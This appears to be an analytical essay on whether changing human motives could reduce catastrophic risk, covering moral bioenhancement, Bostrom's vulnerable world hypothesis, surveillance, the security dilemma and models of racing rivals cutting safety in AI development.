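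James therefore proposed to conscript all young people for some years into an army "enlisted against Nature". They would work in mines and foundries, wash dishes, build roads and join the fishing fleets in December. This service would keep the military virtues alive and spread hardship beyond those born to it, which would be fairer. This part of the plan channels existing motives, but James also hoped to change motives modestly. People proud of belonging to a conquering nation might learn to feel ashamed of a country that was vile in any way.

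The Spectator's *The Military Spirit and Pragmatism* (1910) called James's proposal enticing but probably unattainable. Even if it succeeded, a government that had trained a generation to obey and endure could send it to the front instead of the mines. The plan also dates from an age of mass armies. If a few technicians can launch a devastating attack, they do not need a warlike population behind them. A calmer public might still help, because popular excitement can push leaders into war. James thought this had happened to President McKinley in 1898, after newspapers had printed the word "war" in huge letters for three months.

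In 1932 the League of Nations invited Albert Einstein to exchange letters with a thinker of his choice, and he asked the psychoanalyst Sigmund Freud how to free humanity from war. In *Why War?*, Einstein and Freud (1933) agreed that states would have to submit to a common authority with enough force to impose its decisions. Einstein blamed the failure to create one on rulers who craved power and people who profited from arms. He wondered how this small group could persuade so many people to die, and concluded that humans must have a lust for hatred and destruction.

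Freud believed in an aggressive instinct and saw no likelihood of suppressing it. He suggested diverting it away from war, though unlike James he did not say into what. He also wanted to strengthen its opposite, Eros, the instinct that binds people together, by encouraging love and a sense of what people have in common. Diverting aggression would channel an existing motive, while strengthening Eros would change people's motives, though the aim is to counteract aggression.

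A sense of community may redirect hostility toward outsiders rather than remove it. Freud noticed that hatred of outsiders helped to hold the Bolsheviks together. The Greeks' feeling of kinship made their wars with one another less brutal, but it didn't prevent those wars or stop Greek cities from joining the Persians against rival Greek cities.

Freud put more hope in culture, which he thought had slowly strengthened the intellect and turned aggression inwards. He wrote that pacifists like himself and Einstein had gone beyond disapproving of war and could no longer stand it. This is a full change of motive, since someone who finds war unbearable needs no outlet for an urge to fight. But Freud could not say how long the rest of humanity would take to feel the same way, and he compared such remedies to mills that grind so slowly that people starve before the flour is ready.

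In 1950 Russell gave a fuller list of motives, naming four desires that nobody can satisfy: acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and the love of power. Acquisitiveness can outlast need. Two Estonian girls who had nearly starved in a famine had plenty to eat when they came to live with his family, but they spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. Rivalry is stronger, since many people will accept poverty if it ruins a competitor. Vanity, the wish for attention, grows with fame. The love of power is the strongest of the four in the lives of important men. Russell did not want to abolish it, because it also drives reformers and scientists. He thought that whether it does good or harm depends on the social system and the person's abilities.

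He added the love of excitement to these motives, saying it made crowds cheer declarations of war. He recommended harmless outlets, and joked that cities should have pools of mechanical sharks where anyone who advocated preventive war would spend two hours a day. More seriously, he suggested that more people should experience the thrill of discovery and invention. But discovery and invention are not always harmless. Evans recreated horsepox partly to show that it was possible, and a society that turned its restless people into inventors might have fewer brawls but more laboratories doing dangerous work.

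Russell thought people hate what they fear, and that an international system which removed the fear of war would quickly improve how ordinary people think and feel. Such a system would change a motive by changing the circumstances that produce it, without drugs or moral instruction. He also hoped to widen sympathy, and cited the campaign against slavery as proof that sympathy can move governments. In 1833 British taxpayers agreed to pay many millions to free the slaves in Jamaica, though the money went to the slaves' owners.

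Russell ended the lecture by saying that the world mainly needed intelligence, which schools know how to foster. In *Icarus* he had said that the heart mattered as much as the head. He partly reconciled the two views by arguing that people who understood their own interests would stop fighting, since even the winners of both world wars had ended up poorer. But this argument holds only if understanding can overcome rivalry, and he had just told his audience that people readily ruin themselves to ruin a competitor.

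### The case for moral bioenhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have revived the idea of changing motives through biology. Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), defend what they call moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to strengthen moral dispositions, chiefly altruism and a sense of justice. Their argument has five premises:

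1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Technology is giving more and more people the means to cause "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever.
3. Human moral psychology evolved in small societies with simple tools, where people could affect only their surroundings and the near future.
4. Even if very few people want to cause mass destruction, a huge population is bound to include some of them, unless humanity improves morally on a large scale.
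5. Education and other traditional methods are probably not enough to bring about that improvement.

They conclude that researchers should urgently look for biological means of moral improvement, and that people should use them alongside education.

John Harris, a British philosopher, called the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them "manifestly absurd". He pointed to a man who had stopped a terrorist attack, and argued that a vaccine which permanently prevents a pandemic may save as many people as the disease would have killed. Persson and Savulescu reply that such chances are rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get a chance to save that many. Wiping out smallpox took ten years and work in every country, whereas a coordinated release of the virus at major airports could spread it far more quickly.

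They add that a life resembles a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed and stands only if nearly all of them stay in place. Killing someone is therefore enough to take away her whole future, but saving her once does not guarantee it, since something else may kill her the next day.

These examples make the first premise plausible for a person acting alone. But societies do not leave protection to individuals. Persson and Savulescu themselves mention that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. These measures did not require making pilots more altruistic first. The ease of doing harm is a reason for some kind of protection, but it supports locks and inspections as much as it supports drugs that change motives.

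Persson and Savulescu's premise about technology is a forecast that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth during this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. But one of their examples, a terrorist who hides dirty bombs in twenty huge cities, falls far short of Ultimate Harm because humanity would survive. If mass murder becomes easy while extinction remains very hard, humanity will have more time to learn from disasters, as Haldane hoped.

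Evolution may also constrain morality less than Persson and Savulescu suggest. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people have extended moral concern far beyond their own group through culture, especially where they feel secure. The campaign against slavery succeeded without any change in human biology. Persson and Savulescu can answer that morality has improved too slowly in the past for us to rely on that pace now that such powerful weapons exist, a worry Freud expressed with his image of slow-grinding mills. But they would need a treatment that works faster than culture, and experiments with existing drugs have so far produced only small and uneven changes in moral behaviour.

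Harris also objected that stupidity and incompetence can be as dangerous as wickedness. Persson and Savulescu agree, and say they claim only that moral improvement is necessary to remove the danger. They also do not want to halt science while they wait, because finding the treatment depends on it. But the same advances in biology that might yield a drug for altruism may also make it possible to create new pathogens, and the drug may not come first.

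### Freedom to do wrong

Harris's main objection was that a drug ensuring that people did what they knew to be right would deprive them of a valuable freedom. He wrote that freedom lies in the space between knowing the good and doing it, and drew on John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, which describes human beings as able to stand but free to fall. He also thought the drug unnecessary because better reasoning would be enough to improve conduct.

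Persson and Savulescu answer the objection about freedom with a dilemma. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine their choices, then a treatment that causes them to do right more often leaves them as free as before. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then no treatment could completely control what people do. Either way, a person whose altruism came from a drug would act for the same reasons as someone born generous, whom nobody considers unfree.

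The answer works well for treatments that people choose for themselves, but it is weaker against the worry that somebody else has decided which motives a person should have. A compulsory drug subjects its recipients to the will of its designers in a way that an inborn generous temperament, which nobody planned, does not.

The two philosophers went further in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012). They imagined a computer that monitors everybody's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. The would-be murderer then changes his mind. They accepted that he would lose the freedom to kill, but thought that saving lives might justify the loss. The machine is closer to suppression than to moral improvement, because it leaves a violent person's character alone until he is about to act.

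As for better reasoning, Harris himself remarked on how bad people are at doing what they know they should. If he is right, teaching them more about what they should do will often fail to change how they act. Persson and Savulescu would pursue better reasoning and better motives together.

### Who would take it, and who would give it?

People who enjoy cruelty or want to end the world have little reason to take a drug that would remove those desires. Suppose a country of ten million people contains a thousand who would commit mass murder if they could. If 99 per cent of everyone else takes a perfectly effective drug but nine in ten of the dangerous people refuse it, 900 dangerous people remain even though almost 99 per cent of the country has taken it. Bostrom also doubted that changing motives could shrink the apocalyptic residual enough.

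Even well-meaning people have a reason not to take the treatment. Suppose its side effects are as bad for each person as losing $100, and each treatment makes a million other people safer by an amount worth a tenth of a cent to each. Other people gain a total of $1,000 from every treatment, but the person who takes it bears the whole $100 loss. The same kind of externality led to neglected drains at Pirbright. The people most willing to accept the loss are already altruistic.

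Persson and Savulescu anticipated the problem of refusal in their first paper on the subject, in 2008, and argued that if safe and effective treatments appeared, governments should make them compulsory, like education or fluoride in drinking water. Compulsion would deal with most refusals and with the unequal burdens, but it would give the state power over its citizens' motives. Russell had described this danger when discussing eugenics. He wrote that reformers imagine people like themselves will administer their reform, but average officials end up administering it. He thought a government allowed to sterilise people it considered imbeciles would in time treat opposition to itself as proof of imbecility. Officials in charge of a drug for altruism could likewise treat protest as proof that someone lacked altruism.

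In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu concede that morally flawed people would have to decide how to use moral enhancement. Flawed people also run schools and courts, which still do some good. But pupils can grow up to reject what a school taught them, whereas a drug that changed what people want might also remove their wish to object.

The difficulty is greater between states, because a government that made its leaders and soldiers gentler would take a risk if its rivals did not do the same, and inspectors cannot measure kindness the way they count missiles. Einstein felt compelled to qualify his own pacifism after Hitler came to power, according to the introduction to his letters with Freud. Persson and Savulescu's proposal partly answers this difficulty, because the sense of justice they want to strengthen includes a readiness to resist cheats and aggressors, so a just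 state need not be defenceless. But two states can still go to war if each is convinced that justice is on its side.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, extended this worry to individuals in *Moral Bioenhancement and Agential Risks* (2017). Torres argued that stronger moral dispositions would make some dangerous people safer and others more dangerous. A callous murderer might stop if he felt his victims' pain, but someone who already believes that killing is a moral duty might become more determined. Freud and Russell had warned that noble motives can disguise destructive ones, whereas in Torres's case the killer's compassion may be entirely sincere.

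Persson and Savulescu's own argument shows how this could happen. They assume that human life is normally better than non-existence, and accept that where it is worse, killing someone can benefit him. A person who believes that almost every life contains more suffering than happiness could then see what they call Ultimate Harm as the greatest possible kindness, and making her more compassionate would give her a stronger reason to cause it. She might still hold back out of a sense of justice, because other people have a right to decide about their own lives. Otherwise, someone would have to change her belief, and that would take argument rather than a drug that strengthens altruism.

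A voluntary scheme might therefore be worse than none, because sincere fanatics could be eager to take the treatment while callous people refused it. Torres concluded that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

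## Models of who might use a destructive technology

Persson and Savulescu's case for moral bioenhancement depends partly on how much safer the world would be if fewer people were willing to commit mass destruction, or if fewer were able to. Simple models can help to estimate both effects.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

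Bostrom imagined an alternative history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might look like. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He supposed that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have faced a dilemma. If he kept the danger to himself, his colleagues would go on publishing, but if he explained it, he would spread the knowledge. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal, and sooner or later people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

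The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, with many wanting money, power or status and a few belonging to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

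### Four vulnerabilities and their motives

The easy bomb is a Type 1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the very few people who would want to cause it, is enough to bring it about. How easy it must be depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen able to kill billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

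In a Type 2a vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary strategic motives, above all fear. By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers could strike back after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because their submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagined a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. A first strike would then devastate the other side and might leave the attacker almost unharmed. Two governments that preferred peace could still go to war, because each would fear that the other was about to strike first.

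In Type 2b, many people each do a little damage out of nothing more than the ordinary wish for gain or convenience, and together they cause devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that everyday driving and heating would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C. The drains at Pirbright involved the same kind of externality on a much smaller scale.

Type 0 requires no bad motive. People who cooperate well and take normal care decide to use a technology, but a hidden flaw in their reasoning leads to disaster. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation happened to be right.

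Real cases can mix these types. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to rule it out. Bostrom thought they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then ignited, it would have been an accident, but one the scientists had risked because they feared a rival.

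### Bostrom's four remedies

Bostrom listed four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, making policing extremely effective at preventing attacks, and establishing effective global governance. He thought halting all invention would be unrealistic and ruinous, but he favoured slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He thought controlling access would help only partly, because it fails once the ingredients are as common as glass.

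His doubts about changing motives rest on a rough estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The figure is low because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. Such a weapon might let an average person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone alive, and he treated each tenfold step as about equally likely.

An invented example shows where such figures come from. Suppose a thousand people would use the weapon, and the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is between one and a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of people who would use it to 500 prevents devastation only if more than 500 are needed, which has about a 10 per cent chance. If a million people would use the weapon and the number needed could be as high as a million, halving the number of users would have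 about a 5 per cent chance of preventing devastation.

Changing motives looks more promising for Type 2a, where only a few states may matter. Making two governments friendlier is hard, but easier than reforming almost every would-be mass murderer on Earth. Bostrom remarked that a world where a first strike was safe would be much less alarming if the rival states regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

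For Type 2b, Bostrom imagined an act that saves each person a fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guessed that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity, judging by how little most people give to global charity. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, someone earning $30,000 would hold out until the gain reached $600 rather than $300. This would prevent the devastation if the gain were $450, but at $200 people would have resisted anyway, and at $1,500 they would still give in.

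Bostrom allowed that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than they give to charity. He also thought that a small increase in benevolence could help indirectly, by building support for stronger institutions. The indirect effect may be more promising, because voters who would not give up $1,500 voluntarily to avoid causing harm might accept a law that charged everyone $2,000 for the harmful act. The charge would channel their wish for gain into avoiding the act.

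### Fewer holders or safer holders

In a simple model of Type 1, *N* people hold a weapon, and each has the same independent probability *p* of using it in any year. The chance that a particular holder refrains is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The yearly risk of at least one use is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation is likely to last if a single use of the technology destroys it. When *p* is small, the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by *Np*. The table applies both formulas to invented numbers.

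| Holders | Yearly chance that each acts | Yearly risk | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | about 700 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% | about 8 months |
| 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 39% | about 17 months |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | about 7 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | about 7 years |

Halving the probability lowers the risk from 63 to 39 per cent a year, but the world would still have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving ten years. The last two rows are the same because only the product of *N* and *p* matters when *p* is small. Having a tenth as many holders therefore reduces the risk as much as making each holder a tenth as likely to act. The practical choice depends on whether *N* or *p* can be reduced by a factor of ten or a hundred.

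Control of nuclear weapons has relied on keeping the number of holders small. Fissile material is scarce, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Sotos counted only two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, who could end civilisation with them. By contrast, no known drug or form of education makes people a hundred times less likely to commit mass murder. But keeping the number of holders low is far easier than reducing it later. Once a method needs only common materials and published knowledge, nobody can withdraw it, and the same is true of an open-weight AI model that thousands of people have downloaded.

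Sotos suggested that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations because biotechnology tends to destroy them. To estimate how many people on Earth might one day have such a weapon, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If a new technique gave 10,000 people the power to end civilisation, and each had a yearly chance of one in ten million of using it, the chance that someone would use it would reach 1 per cent in about ten years. If a million people had that power, each would have to be a hundred times less likely to use it to keep the risk the same, and Sotos doubted that human nature allows this.

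His author counts show how many people have relevant training, but not how many could carry out an attack. A holder in his model must be able to make the weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation. He accepted that far fewer people were engineering artificial organisms, and good defences would reduce the number further. He had no data for *p*, which in his model also includes incompetence and faulty design.

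The assumption that a single use ends everything also matters, because the estimated lifetime depends heavily on what counts as the end. Sotos generalised an earlier model by Cooper, in which ten billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. This implies about a thousand attacks in the first year, yet the population took 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000. Presumably it took so long because each attack also reduced the number of potential attackers.

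Real holders also differ in how likely they are to use the weapon. If one person in a million is certain to use it and the rest never would, the average probability is still one in a million, but the yearly risk is 100 per cent rather than 63 per cent. Sotos noted that uneven probabilities raise the risk in this way, but they also make screening useful, because excluding that one person would remove the whole risk.

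Bostrom thought screening could help most in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, while only specialists in certain laboratories could use it. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access. He saw two weaknesses in such schemes. Dangerous people can look for a country with laxer rules, and the rules mainly protect samples of germs, although information is increasingly the greater worry.

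The formula fits rival states poorly because their decisions are not independent. Each government's readiness to strike depends on what it expects the other to do, so disarming one could remove the other's fear or tempt it to attack.

### What surveys reveal about destructive motives

Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he had no measurement to support this. The closest research concerns a milder attitude. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, defined the need for chaos as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of established order. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". On a scale from 0 to 1, a sample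 of 1,004 American adults scored 0.17 on average, and most scored close to zero.

Estimates of how many people score high depend on where researchers set the cutoff. An early abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website reported that up to 40 per cent of Americans had chaotic motives to some degree. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* gives about 15 per cent, based on a later study, *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021).

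High scores were most common among people who would take risks for status and who also felt marginalised. Petersen and colleagues concluded that some people want to destroy the existing order because they hope to rise in whatever replaces it. This is a form of wanting to dominate. It differs from the motive of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because someone who hopes to gain status from chaos has to survive it. Arceneaux and colleagues also found a group who seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake, and who seem closer to the people Bostrom feared.

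Far fewer people would act than such answers suggest. Respondents can agree with a statement without intending to act on it, and some agree with almost anything, though Petersen and colleagues got similar results after adding statements worded the other way round. They mainly studied whether people said they would share hostile rumours about politicians. The 2021 study's researchers told PsyPost (2022) that many high scorers seemed to imagine rebuilding institutions without violence. If even one in a thousand of that 15 per cent of Americans attempted mass murder each year, there would be tens of thousands of attempts annually, far more than occur.

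Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, studied attitudes and intentions somewhat closer to actual violence. Among 817 German-speaking participants, those with a greater need for chaos were more likely to justify political violence and to say they would use illegal or violent means themselves. But stating an intention is very different from acquiring a weapon and using it.

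Surveys can also miss the people who matter most, because someone planning an attack has good reason to lie or refuse to take part. Attitudes change too. When Petersen and colleagues questioned the same people again weeks or months later, the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.7. A background check done when a laboratory hires a virologist is therefore weak evidence of her state of mind ten years later.

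The samples are also too small to detect a very rare willingness to kill millions. Petersen and colleagues ran eight surveys with a total of 10,921 participants. Even if all of them had answered honestly and none had been willing, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit would be about one willing person in 3,600, or about 275 among a million holders of the technology.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thought they would probably have used them had they obtained them. This suggests that *p* is above zero, at least for organised groups, but two cases are far too few to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million.

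### Watching everybody

Bostrom thought changing motives would achieve little against Type 1 dangers, so he turned to policing that stops attacks before they happen. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI systems. If the software detects suspicious activity, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He calculated that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

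Surveillance could in principle reduce the risk roughly a hundredfold, which changing motives cannot do. If a million people held the technology, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and the police stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the yearly risk of at least one attack would fall from 63 to 1 per cent.

Accuracy would be a problem, however. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotters and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag eight million innocent people, a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expected that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

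The more serious objection is that universal surveillance is also a powerful tool for domination. A government that can catch a bomb-maker before he acts can also catch the organisers of a strike or an opposition party. Hobbes's sovereign had the same passions as his subjects, but he could not watch every subject at once. Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. In a footnote he described a ruler whose AI police could suppress any resistance and whose robots could replace human workers, so he could kill much of the population without causing a revolt or wrecking the economy. He added that such a ruler would probably also have less reason to kill.

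The system would have to work everywhere, because a single attacker in an unwatched country could release a pandemic. Bostrom accepted that a state which refused to watch its citizens, even on constitutional privacy grounds, would endanger everyone else. Some authority would need the power to compel it. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government with that power, there might be no rival left to show that a better system was possible. Surveillance would also do little about Type 2a. Bostrom thought it might even make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could effectively tax, conscript and persuade their people.

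Bostrom considered building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He admitted that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve any use of the recordings, which would have irrelevant details removed. Like Madison's separation of powers, this safeguard would fail if one body came to control the others. Bostrom also argued that building a system carefully in calm times might keep people from building a worse one in a panic.

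Whether surveillance is worth accepting depends on the size of the danger it would prevent. Suppose that surveillance brought a 1 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as devastation. A world facing a 63 per cent yearly risk of devastation should accept surveillance, but a world facing a 0.1 per cent risk would become about ten times less safe by doing so. Nobody knows *N* and *p* well enough to say which world we live in, and officials who want the power to watch everybody have a reason to assume that the risk is high. Bostrom made no overall judgement and said almost nothing about how great the dangers of surveillance might be.

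### Deradicalisation as an alternative

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objected in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom paid little attention to how people come to join the apocalyptic residual. He argued that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce many of its members. He named the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysics graduate in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth.

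If Ćirković is right, surveillance could create a vicious circle in which harsher policing embitters more people, who make the world more vulnerable and so seem to justify still harsher policing. He proposed resisting totalitarianism and deradicalising people who might become destructive, but accepted that something like Bostrom's surveillance system might be necessary if the world were unlucky enough.

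Surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of an attack even if it made more people want to carry one out. If constant watching doubled the number of people who wanted to attack but stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the yearly risk in the earlier example would be 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the number had stayed the same and 63 per cent without surveillance. Surveillance would have to make attackers a hundred times more common to cancel the benefit. The danger that the watchers will abuse their power is a stronger objection, because that power grows as they get better at detecting plotters.

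The evidence for the effect is also thin, since Ćirković's main example is fictional. The surveys offer some indirect support, because they link destructive attitudes to feelings of lost status, which governments might be able to reduce. But they took place mostly in democracies, so totalitarianism cannot be the only cause. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even halving the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation would achieve little. Ćirković replied that deradicalisation could still gain time, and that some attacks would need a minimum number of people cooperating. Deradicalisation is also much less dangerous than universal surveillance if it fails.

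His other proposal was to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map would help governments decide which materials and methods to restrict before many people could use them. But a detailed map of the easiest ways to destroy civilisation would also help attackers, and its makers would face Szilard's dilemma about whom to tell.

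## Models of races between rival states and companies

Rivals can bring about destruction that none of them wants, unlike the members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who seek it. Two governments that want only to be left alone may each build a dangerous machine because the other might, and two companies that would both rather go slowly may speed up for the same reason.

### The security dilemma

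Scholars of international relations use the security dilemma to explain the case of the two governments. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who says the dilemma exists when many of the means a state uses to protect itself "decrease the security of others". A frightened state buys tanks. Its neighbour sees the tanks but doesn't realise that fear prompted the purchase, so it buys tanks too, which seems to confirm the first state's fear. In this way states with compatible goals can end up at war.

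Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm, when they would gain little by exploiting others, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The dilemma is also less severe when defence is easier than attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

AI does badly on that last condition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. AI may both strengthen a country's cyber defences and break into a rival's. Analysts disagree about whether it will favour attack in general. Some fear that it could find an enemy's hidden submarines, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks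 countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Either way, a state that fears a first strike may be quick to shoot in a crisis.

### One aggressor among peaceful neighbours

The security dilemma can start with two frightened states, whereas *The Parable of the Tribes* (Schmookler, 1984) starts with several tribes that want peace and one that wants conquest. The aggressor may destroy a neighbour, or conquer it and remake it for its own use. Another tribe may flee to poorer land, and another may defend itself successfully, but only by copying whatever makes the aggressor strong. All four outcomes spread the ways of power, so over thousands of years the societies that remain are those organised for power.

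Schmookler did not blame human nature for this. The process he describes requires only creatures inventive enough to build civilisations and capable of aggression when circumstances call for it.

The parable counts against any attempt to change motives that reaches only some of the parties. If nine tribes in ten took a perfectly effective treatment for aggression, they would still face the tenth, with the same four possible outcomes. Tribes that chose to defend themselves might remain gentle, but they would need soldiers, secrecy and obedience, and would probably promote people who were good at using them. Schmookler thought that a region that had made peace would stay exposed to outside aggressors. His remedy was a world order that uses power to control power, though he admitted that he did not know how to achieve it.

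Schmookler may have made conquest look too easy. Nine peaceful tribes can form an alliance, and where defence is easy, as in Jervis's milder cases, a tribe can protect itself without changing its way of life much. Schmookler also accepted that weak societies may survive for centuries before a stronger one attacks them. This makes his theory hard to refute, since the survival of a weak society never counts against it. He claimed only that selection for power was one important force in history among others.

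### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically, with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

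A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival builds a safe AI first, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The equilibrium risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

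Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with *μ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
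| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. So does a larger *μ*, which means that skill matters more and teams gain less by skimping on precautions. Extra teams usually raise the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues favoured mergers. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent for two teams to about 1.3 per cent for five.

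Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. However, each team in the model moves only once, and information looks safer when rivals can watch each other and respond.

Enmity is how much a team minds losing, which may fall because the team has grown less hostile or because the winner will share the benefits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's average payoff. For two teams that know each other's capability, with *μ* = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises that payoff from 0.17 to 0.44. Even a selfish team might therefore agree in advance to share. But the formula assumes that the winner loses nothing by sharing, which is closer to the truth for a new medicine than for military command.

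Racing may also leave researchers knowing less about how to control AI at each level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI to study safety before the next replaces it.

### When a pause serves a selfish state

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most hostile teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, so when such a team is about to lose the race, it risks nothing by gambling. But even a government that fears Chinese or American supremacy may consider extinction far worse.

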